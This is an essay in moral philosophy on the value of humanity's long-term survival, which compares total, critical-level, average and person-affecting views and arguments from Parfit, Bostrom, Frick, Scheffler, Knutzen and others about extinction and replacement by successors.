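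In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole possible history were a day, civilisation so far would have lasted a fraction of a second.

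With today's population, a war that kills everyone would cause only about 80 million more deaths than one that kills 99% of people, so the extra deaths can't explain Parfit's judgement. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The key difference seems to be that, if humanity survives, others will live on after them, and philosophers disagree about why that matters so much.

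Parfit described two groups who would share his view for different reasons. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would mourn the happiness that future people would have had. Other people think the sum of happiness has little value in itself. They care about what the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": science, the arts, and moral progress towards a just world community. For them, extinction is terrible because the highest achievements would have come in later centuries. Their concern is not only about welfare, since they would value a great symphony even if its audience could have been just as well off without it.

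### How many lives are at stake

Bostrom's 2013 paper estimates how many future lives would be lost to extinction. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) therefore saves a hundred million lives in expectation (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸).

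The number of possible future lives is far larger if humanity leaves Earth. Bostrom estimated at least 10³² century-long lives if we settle the stars, and 10⁵² if simulated minds count. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) quotes a passage in which he gives the larger figure only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and concludes that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is still worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His inputs actually give 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times the number he claimed.

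These calculations treat creating a life as equivalent to saving one, which is a moral assumption. They also assume that if we avoid extinction now, humanity will last its full billion years. The paper *High risk, low reward* challenges the second assumption. In its simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If r is 20 per cent, this equals the value of only four centuries.

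In this model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, however high the risk is. A higher risk leaves more to remove but shortens the future we save, and the two effects cancel. So eliminating this century's risk is worth only one more century of human existence. If we instead measure the reduction in percentage points, as Bostrom did, its value is the size of the reduction times v/r. He assumed a billion people at a time, so v is a billion lives, and his reduction is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ / 0.2 = 50 lives rather than a hundred million.

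If later centuries are better than ours, reducing existential risk is worth more, but its value stays modest when the risk is high. Suppose a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now, so that the hundredth century is worth 10,000 times as much as the present one. At a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth less than five present centuries. At a constant 0.2 per cent, it is worth almost 50,000. The paper therefore concludes that people who think existential risk is very high have less reason to consider its reduction astronomically valuable, unless they also think the danger will soon pass. It finds this last claim, the *time of perils* hypothesis, poorly supported.

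Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives would require the risk to fall to about one in ten million per century and stay there. That is a strong assumption, but so is a constant risk of 20 per cent. Expected values are sensitive to small chances of a very safe future, so someone who gives a 1 per cent chance to the risk falling that far after this century should still value Bostrom's reduction in risk at around a million lives.

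### What makes a life go well

Counting lives doesn't help us choose between futures with the same number of people. That choice requires a theory of welfare, and Parfit distinguishes three kinds.

On *hedonistic* theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. Love is good because it makes people happy, and compassion is good because it leads them to relieve one another's suffering. A pill that had the same effects would be just as good. One version measures experiences by how much people prefer them while having them, so an experience can be good without being pleasant. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric. On this version, someone might also be better off grieving for a friend than feeling pleasantly numb. But only experiences count, so a man whose wife secretly despises him is no worse off if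 he never finds out.

On *desire-fulfilment* theories, a person's life goes best when their desires are fulfilled. Most people want to be loved and not merely to feel loved, so the deceived husband is worse off on this view. But not every desire can plausibly count. Parfit imagines meeting a sick stranger and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger recovers long after Parfit has forgotten him. It is hard to believe that this makes Parfit's own life go better, so he suggests counting only desires about one's own life.

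Under this restriction, fulfilling a wish to be loved benefits the person who has it, because the wish is about her own life. A compassionate wish for a stranger's recovery is mostly about the stranger's life, so its fulfilment benefits the stranger but not the person who felt the compassion, unless she also wanted to be the one who helped. For example, if an exile's mistakes as a father ruin his children's lives, he has failed at something he wanted to do with his own life, so this theory implies that he is worse off even if he never hears what happened to them.

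On *objective-list* theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, moral goodness, developing one's abilities, and being a good parent, and his examples of bad things include being deceived, manipulated or deprived of liberty. Love can be on such a list in its own right, and compassion might belong there as part of moral goodness. Parfit also mentions a combined view, on which what is good for people is to have things like knowledge and mutual love while strongly wanting them. On this view, love without any pleasure would be worthless, and so would many pleasures that people take in other things.

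Hedonism implies the simplest ranking of the test futures. If people are equally happy in isolated comfort, guided contentment and successors, these three futures are equally good. Modest community is worse because it has fewer people and they are only moderately happy.

On the desire theory, how well the inhabitants' lives go depends on what they want. Parfit argues that we should also consider what people would have wanted had their lives gone differently. This matters for people in isolated comfort who have lost all interest in friendship and so may seem to lack nothing. If they are mildly glad to be alone but would have been extremely glad to have friends, a life with friends would have been better for them. In guided contentment, anyone who wants to change the way of life has a frustrated desire. If the founders also made sure that nobody would ever want to change it, that objection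 no longer applies, which seems to judge the founders far too leniently. People in modest community have disappointments, but they may still have most of what they want from life as a whole. The successors do well if their own desires are fulfilled.

An objective-list theorist can say more directly what is wrong. Isolated comfort lacks love, although its people may have plenty of knowledge and beauty. Guided contentment has love but lacks liberty, and arguably involves manipulation. Modest community has both love and liberty, so its people may have the best lives of all despite being less happy. How well the successors' lives go depends on whether they have the things on the list, and perhaps on whether the same list applies to them. The theorist can't rank isolated comfort against guided contentment without first deciding how much love and liberty are worth.

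These verdicts are probably closest to what most people think, but someone who prefers solitude, knows what friendship is like and has thought it over may reasonably ask why others get to declare her life worse. The opposing theory also has difficulties. For example, it implies that a man who could do great mathematics but most wants to count blades of grass would be better off counting them. Parfit left the choice between the theories open.

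### How lives add up

Welfare theories are ways to compare lives, but the test futures also differ in how many lives they contain. On the *total view*, one outcome is better than another if it has a greater sum of welfare. This leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of people with wonderful lives, there is a better one made up of a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

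Conclusions like the Repugnant Conclusion are hard to avoid, as Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox shows. Suppose that a million people live at welfare level 10, and that we add another million who live at level 4 and never affect the original group. The added people's lives are worth living, so it is hard to believe that their existence makes things worse. If both groups had instead lived at level 8, that would seem better, because welfare would be more equal and the worse-off would gain more than the better-off would lose. It follows that two million people at level 8 are no worse than one million at level 10, which many people don't believe. If adding the extra people was an improvement, then the larger population is better, and repeating the argument leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit admitted that he had not found a theory of population that solved this and related problems.

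*Critical-level* views subtract a fixed amount, c, from each person's welfare before adding up the results. An extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above c. A positive c avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it also means that adding people whose lives are worth living but whose welfare is below c makes the world worse. *Variable-value* views multiply average welfare by a function of population size that flattens out as the population grows, so extra people add almost nothing to the value of a huge population.

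The choice between these views can reverse the ranking of modest community and isolated comfort. Suppose we accept an objective-list theory and put the people in modest community at level 8, because of their friendships, and the people in isolated comfort at level 5. Suppose also that 10¹⁵ people ever live in modest community and 10¹⁷ in isolated comfort.

| Population view | Modest community | Isolated comfort |
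|---|---|---|
| Total view | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Critical level of 4 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |
| Critical level of 6 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | −10¹⁷ |
| Variable value, near a ceiling of 1 | 8 | 5 |

On the total view, a future of isolated comfort is better by a factor of more than 60, even though every life in it is worse. Someone who wants love to matter in the choice between futures can't just add it to a theory of welfare, because the number of lives may outweigh it.

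### People and animals who exist anyway

The total and critical-level views are *additive*, meaning that each life contributes its own amount to the value of the world, regardless of who else exists. Variable-value views and the average view, which ranks populations by their average welfare, are not additive. Tarsney and Thomas argue that it is harder than it looks to escape arguments like Bostrom's by accepting a non-additive view, because of the *background population*, which is everyone whose existence and welfare don't depend on what we choose. It includes people and animals who have already died, and perhaps distant aliens.

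The average view shows how this works. Suppose the background population has Z members with average welfare c, and we add X people with average welfare w. The average for the whole world then changes by

X(w − c)/(X + Z)

If Z is enormous, the bottom of this fraction is almost the same whatever we do, so only the top matters. The top is exactly the quantity we should maximise on a critical-level view with critical level c. Tarsney and Thomas prove that variable-value views behave in the same way, and that several egalitarian views come to resemble additive views that give extra weight to the worse-off.

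The real background population is large. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. If 10¹¹ mammals have been alive at every moment since the dinosaurs died out, with a tenth of them dying each year, about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since then. In one example, Tarsney and Thomas compare raising ten billion present people from welfare level 1 to 1.5 with ensuring that 10¹⁷ future people exist at level 2. On the average view, securing the future is about twice as valuable as helping the present if there is no background population. It is about 4,000 times as valuable with a background population of 10¹³ at average welfare zero, and about 40 million times as valuable with one of 10²⁰, which is almost exactly the ratio on the corresponding critical-level view.

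This can also change the ranking of the test futures. With no background, the average view ranks modest community above isolated comfort, by 8 to 5. If we include 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals with an average welfare of zero, isolated comfort ranks higher, by about 0.66 to 0.01. Tarsney and Thomas also consider giving mammals less weight, based on their lifespans and number of cortical neurons. That cuts the background to about 2.3 × 10¹³, and modest community ranks higher again. It seems very odd that the ranking of two human societies should depend on how much weight we give past mammals.

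An averagist could respond by ignoring everyone her actions can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that she would then no longer be trying to make the world as a whole better. They also show that two people with the same values and information, but living at different times, could work against each other. These are real drawbacks, though some averagists may find them easier to accept than the conclusion about the mice.

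The result has limits even for those who accept the background population. The critical level it produces is the average welfare of that population, which might be very high if the universe is full of flourishing civilisations. Adding ordinary happy humans would then make things worse. Close agreement with an additive view also requires the background to outnumber the future population at stake, which it might not do if humanity settles the galaxy. One egalitarian view, which gives geometrically less weight to each better-off person, never comes to resemble an additive view in any interesting range of cases. It even implies that adding people with excellent lives makes the world worse if enough people elsewhere have slightly better ones. The proofs also don't cover how to evaluate risks, which is central to existential risk reduction, or views on which an extra happy life has no value of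 its own.

### People who would never exist

*Person-affecting* views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Merely possible people lose nothing by not existing, since there is nobody to suffer the loss. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, holds that, other things being equal, a world in which she has a third child is exactly as good as one in which she doesn't. On a view like this, the war that kills everyone is worse than the war that kills 99 per cent mainly because it kills 80 million more people, and extinction might not be bad at all if it happened because everyone freely decided not to have children.

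The most famous reply is the *non-identity problem*. Large policies affect who meets whom and when people have children, so after a century or two these policies change who exists. Suppose we use up the Earth's resources, and people three centuries from now have much worse lives as a result, though still worth living. Those people would never have been born if we had been more careful, so our policy is not worse for any of them. A person-affecting view therefore cannot easily explain why the policy was wrong. In a later talk, Parfit defended the No-Difference View, according to which such effects are just as bad as if they were worse for particular people. He had once hoped that everyone would accept it, but many philosophers still think our reasons are weaker in these cases.

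This reply shows that we should care how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, but not that we should want more of them. A different reply challenges the idea that adding people is neutral. Suppose a couple could have a child with a good life, or the same child with a very good life. If having the child in either case is exactly as good as having no child, then the two lives must be equally good, which is false. A person-affecting theorist can answer that existence and non-existence are not precisely comparable, or that the merely good life is worse only when the couple could have given the child the better one, but either answer makes the view much less simple.

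Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to create a child who will suffer terribly and die young. If that child's misery is a reason against creating it, why isn't a happy child's happiness a reason in favour? One answer is that the miserable child will exist and have a complaint, whereas nobody can complain about never having been born. This distinction is sensible, but any long future will contain some lives that are worse than nothing, and if only those lives counted, extinction would be an improvement apart from its effects on people alive now. Some suffering-focused views reach this alarming conclusion for other reasons.

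In practice, the dispute matters much more on some assumptions about risk than on others. On the person-affecting view, counting only the eight billion people now alive, Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ in existential risk saves 80 lives in expectation. On the total view, it saves 400 if the population stays at eight billion and the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, which is a fairly small difference. On Bostrom's own assumptions, the total view puts the figure at a hundred million lives, more than a million times the person-affecting figure.

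Person-affecting views also have trouble with the test futures. Almost no one who lives in isolated comfort would have existed in modest community, so neither future is worse for the people in the other. Similarly, the successors' arrival harms no human, and the humans they replace never exist. On the total view, there is also nothing to regret about this replacement if the successors have as much welfare as we would have had, but that is because their lives count as fully as ours would have.

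## The value of humanity itself

Many people would regret the successors future even though the newcomers are as happy as we would have been. If they are right to regret it, extinction can destroy something besides welfare. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes "equivalence views", on which extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about, from "further-loss views", on which the absence of humanity afterwards is a loss too. The total view is a further-loss view that counts the missing happiness as the loss, but other further-loss views count something else.

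Owen Clifton, in a paper whose abstract Queen's University has posted, gives a reason to look for a value in humanity besides the total happiness it contains. A dystopia might contain more net happiness than a utopia, presumably because it had more people. Yet it would seem terrible to lose the utopia, and not so terrible to lose the dystopia.

### Sustaining humanity without multiplying people

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value (value for its own sake), much as great works of art, natural wonders and cultures do. Anyone who responds to this value properly will want humanity to survive, but need not want as many people as possible. Similarly, someone who loves the Welsh language will want people to keep speaking it, but that doesn't give her a reason to want Welsh families to have more children.

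If Frick is right, a person can agree with Roberts that adding a happy life makes the world no better and still believe extinction would be terrible. On Frick's view, isolated comfort also loses the huge advantage it had over modest community on the total view, since humanity survives in both.

The reason Frick gives for sustaining humanity has limits. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, quotes him as wanting humanity to survive "in a flourishing state" and as accepting that lives not worth living would outweigh or cancel this reason.

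It is less clear what has this value. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, doubts that many people, when pressed, think humanity is just all living humans. They seem to mean something more like a corporation, which carries on while its members come and go. She notes that Frick asks what the survival of humanity would consist in but gives no positive answer.

If humanity's value belongs to the species alone, all of it survives when more powerful beings keep a few thousand humans in captivity, as we keep pandas. If it belongs to the species together with its arts, institutions and ways of living, only a small part survives. Similarly, a language with ten speakers is still alive, but most people who care about it would say it is in poor condition.

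### How present projects depend on later people

People alive today also have something to lose if nobody comes after them. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks us to imagine that we will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after our deaths.

Scheffler thinks few of us would be indifferent to this because we wouldn't be there to see it, or would try to calculate whether the end of all love outweighed the end of all torture. Most people would be dismayed, and many would lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher might well give up, because a cure could be decades away and even a cure she found tomorrow would help people only briefly. But she already knows she may die before anyone finds a cure, and that doesn't discourage her. Scheffler concludes that, in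 some respects, the survival of other people matters more to us than our own.

Much of the horror in this story comes from the violent deaths of people we love. Scheffler removes it by turning to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for over twenty-five years but everyone can live out a normal life. James imagined people so apathetic that the British government opens pornography shops to keep them interested in sex. Scheffler assumes only that people would lose confidence in the value of many activities and become detached from them. He calls this the *afterlife conjecture*.

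Surprisingly, the conjecture implies that we would be more upset to learn that some strangers will never be born than we are by the certain deaths of everyone we know. Everyone now alive will die before very long, and no government treats this as a crisis.

One objection is that the people in the novel may only be suffering from disappointed expectations. Scheffler replies that a generation who grew up knowing they were the last would more plausibly lack confidence from the start, though he admits this is a guess. A novel is weak evidence of how billions of people would behave, and some would surely go on playing music and looking after one another.

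Scheffler also argues that later people matter to us as more than a cause of our enthusiasm. A mineral deficiency might make us listless too, but we wouldn't treat it as a reason to think our work less worthwhile. That seems right about the cancer researcher. Still, her reason depends on a project she has now, and it doesn't require a very long future. She would be unlikely to stop her research if she learned that humanity had only a million years left.

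The philosopher Toby Handfield accepts that humanity will end eventually and asks when it should. He argues that the most important reasons to delay the end will be partial ones, which arise from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects these to conflict with impartial reasons, which he thinks will eventually favour hastening the end. Scheffler's later work appeals to love of humanity and, according to Fanciullo, to reasons that don't depend on anyone's attachments.

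In Scheffler's thought experiments, the value lies in human projects and traditions, so the effect of the successors depends on what they would do with them. Cancer research would be no use to successors who can't get cancer, but a mathematician might happily carry on, and so might a novelist who expected the successors to read her. But Scheffler also thinks we want to feel socially at home in the world that will exist after our deaths, as if we had merely left a party early, and successors who had never heard of us wouldn't give us that feeling.

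### Unfinished business

Some human projects also have goals that nobody has reached yet. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, partly because it "involves some long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete". He regarded this as a personal preference. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to turn that preference into a reason others could share.

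He distinguishes *perpetuation-value*, the value of keeping something going, from *progress-value*, the value of completing a worthwhile project or getting closer to completing it. He suggests that art has only perpetuation-value, because no painting could ever complete art. Picasso reportedly said after visiting the Lascaux cave that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Science, by contrast, aims at a systematic understanding of nature. Scientists are like runners in a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, and if the team wins, the early runners share the victory even though they are dead. The goal has to be worth reaching for its own sake, since nobody has a reason to finish a pointless project just because somebody started it.

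Knutzen doesn't think justice gives us a reason to continue the human story. If people exist, they should have enough to eat, but that is no reason for people to exist. The chance to find out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be such a reason.

He also denies that the value of progress is just a form of welfare. He would find it meaningful if future people discovered a unified theory of all physical forces, even if it made nobody better off. He imagines a choice between a long future with little cultural achievement and a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. Average welfare is the same in both, so the long future contains more total welfare, but it seems reasonable to prefer the shorter one.

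A critic could say that science that benefits nobody is like people holding lights in a chain to form a beautiful pattern that nobody will ever see. Knutzen has some sympathy with this worry, but he replies that science aims at something valuable and that people can understand it, take part in it and find meaning in it. This distinguishes science from the lights, although someone who grounds value in welfare could reply that the participants' sense of meaning is a benefit to them.

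On this view, the value lies in the shared project. Knutzen doesn't have to treat humanity as a being with interests of its own, just as a runner can want her team to win without thinking the team is anything more than its members. But he accepts the awkward consequence that this reason to avoid extinction would not apply if humanity had never started any such projects, or if it one day completed them all. He therefore offers it as one reason among several.

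Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, replies that Knutzen defines the reason for humanity to survive too narrowly. Knutzen draws on the philosopher Susan Wolf, who thinks people's lives have meaning when they actively engage in worthwhile projects they care about. Some of these projects, such as building the Sagrada Família, can be finished, but making art has no end point and keeping slavery illegal takes continual effort. Wolf also thinks a person with an empty life has a reason to start something worthwhile. If the same is true of humanity, it would have a reason to survive even if it were idle.

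Masny also disputes the importance of history. Knutzen objects that, on the total view, a single crowded generation could be better than a trillion generations, and he says that his own view is essentially historical. Masny compares a future in which billions of people complete science in five decades with one in which the same number complete it over five thousand years, with equal effort and collaboration, and finds the two equally meaningful.

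His reply assumes that meaning works the same way for humanity as for a person. If it does, Knutzen's view becomes more plausible but less distinctive, because extinction is then bad mainly because it deprives us of a valuable future, as on the total view.

The two versions differ if the successors ignore our science, start again from nothing, and eventually understand nature as well as we would have. On Masny's version, there is little reason for regret, so long as their projects matter as ours would have. On Knutzen's, our project is left unfinished and somebody else completes a similar one. If the successors instead inherit our libraries and continue from there, it is hard to see a reason for regret on either version. Knutzen does write of future human beings carrying the baton, but the comparison with a relay race doesn't require the runners to belong to one species.

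The project could also survive with only a few thousand physicists, who might finish it in a world that had lost nearly everything else people care about.

### Responsibility, ancestors and the universe

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that ethics should protect more than humanity's survival. The dissertation *On the Outcry of Mute Things* explains that modern technology has given people new powers, including the power to end humanity through the cumulative effects of their actions, and that ethics has to catch up. *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023), transnational.live's introduction to Jonas's ideas, words his response as a requirement that the effects of our actions be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". It explains "genuine" in terms of future people's autonomy, dignity, integrity and vulnerability, and adds that people can't be fully human without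 nature.

Jonas based this duty on metaphysics rather than on the rights of future people. Theis (2019), in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, explains that Jonas asked why human beings should exist at all. Part of his answer was that having the capacity for responsibility obliges people to make sure that others will have it after them.

That is a big step, because even if I ought to keep any promise I make, it doesn't follow that there ought always to be people who make promises. To justify it, Jonas must also claim that a world with responsible beings is better in itself than one without them. Many people will find that plausible, but the concept of responsibility gives those who doubt the claim no reason to change their minds.

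If the value lies in this capacity, successors who have it preserve what matters, despite the word "human" in Jonas's formula, but happy successors who can't respond to moral reasons do not. Guided contentment preserves the capacity in a diminished form, because people can still be responsible for how they treat their friends but can do nothing about how their society is organised.

Ord gives several reasons to protect humanity that don't depend on welfare. In *The Precipice*, he borrows Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between the generations. We inherited languages, medicine and institutions from people we can't repay, but we can pass them on. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard go further and argue that even a unanimous decision to cause our own extinction would wrong the forebears who sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because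 it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

These arguments place the value in what past people did, but many of those people hoped for something narrower than humanity's survival. If a farmer cleared stony fields so that her grandchildren could eat, and they did, her work was surely worthwhile even if humanity dies out ten thousand years later. Knutzen is sceptical of such appeals, and adds that past injustices give us reasons to remember them and make amends, but no compelling reason to perpetuate the species. Successors to humanity might fulfil the hopes of people who died for knowledge or freedom, though probably not of those who only wanted descendants.

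Ord also suggests that we can judge humanity's character as we would a person's. He compares humanity to an adolescent who is growing powerful but lacks patience and prudence. The comparison is a fair criticism of how governments handle dangerous technologies, but it doesn't explain what would be lost. Gambling is reckless only if the stake is valuable, so we need a separate account of why the future is valuable before we can call humanity reckless. The same criticism could apply to the successors future if humanity entered it carelessly, but not if people chose it after long reflection.

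Finally, humans may be the only intelligent life in the universe. Ord thinks this would give our survival cosmic significance, because without us there would be nobody to understand the universe or make it more just. Again the value lies in capacities, and the successors might have them to a greater degree than we do. A single village of thoughtful people would also preserve them. The argument would be much weaker if we discovered other civilisations.

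### If equally happy beings replace us

On most of these views, successors who think, respond to moral reasons and continue our work would preserve nearly everything of value. In *Rescuing Conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen gives a stronger objection to replacing us. He argues that we have a reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something more valuable. For example, a college can reasonably refuse to demolish a beautiful old library to make way for a slightly finer one. People who care only about the total amount of value would have to accept the exchange.

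Cohen distinguished this from personal attachment. I may treasure a chipped mug because it was my grandmother's, but nobody else has to care about it. The library is valuable in its own right, and anyone who can see its value has a reason to keep it.

If humanity is valuable in the way the library is, replacing it with equally happy beings is a loss, even though total welfare stays the same. It could be a loss even if the successors were slightly happier. This wouldn't justify keeping humanity however much better the alternative, because Cohen defended only a bias in favour of existing things, not a rule against ever replacing them.

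The comparison is imperfect because people now alive will die in any case. We could keep a species or a culture, but these change too. A Sumerian scribe would recognise very little of modern life, yet most of us don't think humanity has been lost. If humanity can survive five thousand years of slow change, it might also survive slow change into another species. So it matters how the successors came about. Successors who merely occupy the planet after we have gone replace humanity, but those who grew up among us, speak our languages and laugh at our jokes seem to continue it.

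Some people will see this as bias in favour of our own species. Peter Singer and other philosophers call it *speciesism* to give a being's interests less weight merely because of its species, and they compare it to racism. That is a good objection to anyone who says the successors' happiness counts for less than ours. But someone who regrets that successors replaced humans can give a successor's pain exactly as much weight as a human's and still think the world has lost something valuable. Similarly, people who mourn a dead language don't usually think less of those who speak the surviving ones.

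Bernard Williams defended a more partial view in *The Human Prejudice*, that we could be loyal to human beings without believing they have any special importance to the universe. Parents likewise favour their own children without thinking them better than everyone else's. However, this kind of loyalty gives only humans a reason to regret humanity's replacement. If the replacement is a loss from an impartial point of view, the successors should be able to see that too.

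It seems quite reasonable for a modern human to be glad to exist and also to think that something valuable was lost when the Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago. If so, regretting the loss of a species needn't be partiality towards one's own. But few people think that the end of the Neanderthals destroyed most of the future's potential value. A future in which successors replace humanity may similarly involve a real loss without being an existential catastrophe.

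### How much the added value counts

Any value that humanity has besides welfare can conflict with welfare, and then we need to know how much weight to give it. Fanciullo argues that nobody can give a principled answer. He admits that "additional value" views like Frick's seem more attractive at first than the view that only future people's welfare matters, but he thinks these conflicts count against them.

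In his version of extinction, the last generation lives out its life and has no children. He compares this with futures in which people go on being born indefinitely. If all their lives would be miserable, extinction is better. He assumes that Frick and Scheffler would agree, and would say the same if every life were just barely not worth living. If every life were just barely worth living, survival is better. If the lives in that last future are then made slightly worse, one at a time, until none is worth living, at some point survival stops being better than extinction. If only welfare matters, that point comes when the good and bad lives balance. If humanity has value of its own, it should come later, but it is hard to say how much later.

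A defender of added value has trouble comparing extinction with a future in which bad lives only just outnumber good ones. If she says that this future is no better than extinction, Fanciullo replies that humanity's final value is no greater than the difference between one life being barely worth living and barely not. If she says that it is better, she has to pick how many more bad lives would change her answer, and any number seems arbitrary. She could say that this future and extinction are *imprecisely equal*, as Einstein and Bach may be in genius, since one more paper wouldn't have put Einstein ahead. But if bad lives outnumber good ones by enough, survival is plainly worse than extinction, and she can't say where that begins either.

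Suppose there will be a million lives, each worth either 1 or −1, and that humanity's survival is worth another 200,000. Survival is then better than extinction as long as fewer than 600,000 of the lives are bad. If survival is worth only 100,000, the limit is 550,000. Frick's comparison with works of art gives us no way to choose which number to use.

This is a real gap, but anyone who values more than one thing has the same problem, as the objective-list theorist did with love and liberty. Even a hedonist has to decide how much pleasure compensates for a toothache. The welfare view gives clear answers in Fanciullo's cases partly because he stipulates which lives are worth living. In real life somebody would have to make that judgement, and it would also be rather arbitrary. Besides, a long series of tiny steps makes almost any boundary look arbitrary. Some men are bald, for example, even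 though nobody can say which lost hair made them so.

Fanciullo's point about the difference of one life is also weaker than it looks. Suppose that humanity has its extra 200,000 units of value only if total welfare is not negative. Comparisons with extinction then give almost exactly the same results as on the welfare view. But a future with a total welfare of 1,000 is now worth 201,000, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 2,010 units instead of 10, a very large difference when deciding how much to spend on prevention. The real difficulty with this version is that humanity could lose 200,000 units of value because one person's life became slightly worse.

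Fanciullo doesn't claim to have proved that the additional values are unreal, and he allows that the facts about their weight may be hidden from us. His argument shows that defenders of these values need to give more detail, which matters whenever someone asks people to give up welfare for the sake of humanity itself. The argument has much less force when humans and their successors would be equally happy, because any value that only humanity has, however small, would then make it better to keep humanity. If the successors would be 1 per cent happier, we would need to know how large that value is, and its defenders have said very little about that.

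## Love, compassion and interdependence

Love, compassion and interdependence are different things, though people who want existential risk reduction to protect more than survival or total happiness often name them together as if they were one value. Love is an attitude or a relationship, compassion is a response to suffering, and interdependence is a fact about how things affect one another. One can easily exist without the others. For example, almost nobody living in isolated comfort has a close friend, but these people presumably depend on thousands of strangers for their food and medicine.

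### Love as a good and love as a reason

The claim that love makes the future worth saving can mean that a future is better for having love in it, or that people's love for humanity gives them a reason to protect it. A hermit might spend his life preventing pandemics out of love for humanity without caring whether future people love one another. A civil servant who feels nothing for humanity might still think a world with friendship is better than one without.

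Love between people is a *relational good*, meaning that it exists only between beings. It may make their lives go better, as it does on Parfit's objective lists, but someone could also value it apart from any benefit to the people who share it.

The amount of love in isolated comfort depends on what love is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* describes several theories, including union and robust concern. *Union* theorists think love consists in forming a "we" with shared cares and interests, or at least in wanting to. *Robust concern* theorists think it consists in caring about someone for her own sake, which can be one-sided. If robust concern theorists are right, isolated comfort might contain plenty of love, since a man could care deeply about a singer who has never heard of him. Most people will still think something is missing, presumably because nobody cares about him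 in return.

Union theories explain this better, but critics object that lovers who merge their interests lose their independence, and can't sacrifice for each other once each one's interests belong to both. Marilyn Friedman's milder version avoids most of these objections by comparing a couple to a federation, whose members act together but remain separate agents.

Love can be added up like any other good. Suppose again that 10¹⁵ people ever live in modest community and 10¹⁷ in each of the larger futures. Guided contentment then contains roughly a hundred times as many loving families as modest community. Anyone who wanted only to maximize love would choose guided contentment, even though its people can never change how they live.

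### Why a loved person has no substitute

Loving a person seems quite unlike wanting as much of something as possible. In a passage Bagley quotes in *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy*, Harry Frankfurt points out that for someone eager to help the sick or the poor, "any sick or poor person will do". Someone who loves a particular person can't accept a substitute in this way. A man whose daughter has died would not be consoled by meeting another girl who was just as clever and cheerful.

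Frankfurt concluded that love doesn't rest on reasons, because any quality that gave him a reason to love his own children could also be found in somebody else's. Bagley finds this hard to believe. He borrows the example of a man who is devoted to a 1959 baseball card but sees nothing about it worth caring about, which looks more like a compulsion than love.

In *Love as a Moral Emotion*, Velleman tries to explain why a loved person is irreplaceable without giving up the idea that there are reasons for love. He uses Kant's distinction between price and dignity: a thing has a price if an equivalent can replace it, and dignity if nothing can. All people have dignity because of what Kant called their rational nature, which Velleman understands as the capacity to care about things reflectively. Respect for this value stops us from using people merely as means. Love is an optional further response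 to the same value, in which we drop our emotional defences against someone and really look at her.

This seems to imply that everyone is equally lovable, which makes it hard to see how anyone could be special. Velleman answers that judging a value is different from appreciating it. We should judge that all people have the same value, but we properly appreciate that value by attending to each person without comparing her with anyone else.

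If he is right, the birth of a happier person doesn't make up for a death, although the total view allows that exchange. But a health ministry with enough vaccine for only one of two towns still has to compare them. Perhaps it can count everyone equally and save the larger town, while recognising that nothing makes up for the loss of the people it failed to save. Irreplaceability would then affect how we should regard the losses, but not which ones we should prevent.

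### Whether love can reach people who may never exist

Velleman's theory applies to people who already exist. A loved person is what Kant called a "self-existent" end, meaning that in loving her we value her as she is and don't aim to produce her. So love for persons gives us no reason to create more of them. Niko Kolodny's theory, which Bagley also discusses, makes the problem worse. Kolodny thinks that to love someone is to treat your relationship with them as a source of reasons, and nobody alive today has a relationship with a particular person in the year 3000.

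The philosopher Meghan Sullivan is more hopeful. In Big Think's *A philosopher's guide to caring deeply*, she compares future generations to a child whose parents are expecting it. The parents know nothing about the child yet, but they can imagine the life they hope it will have and start providing for it now. This is a good model for how to treat whoever comes after us. It is less helpful about extinction. If humanity dies out, the people we might have loved never exist, so we haven't failed to love them, just as a couple who decide not to have a third child haven't failed to love anybody.

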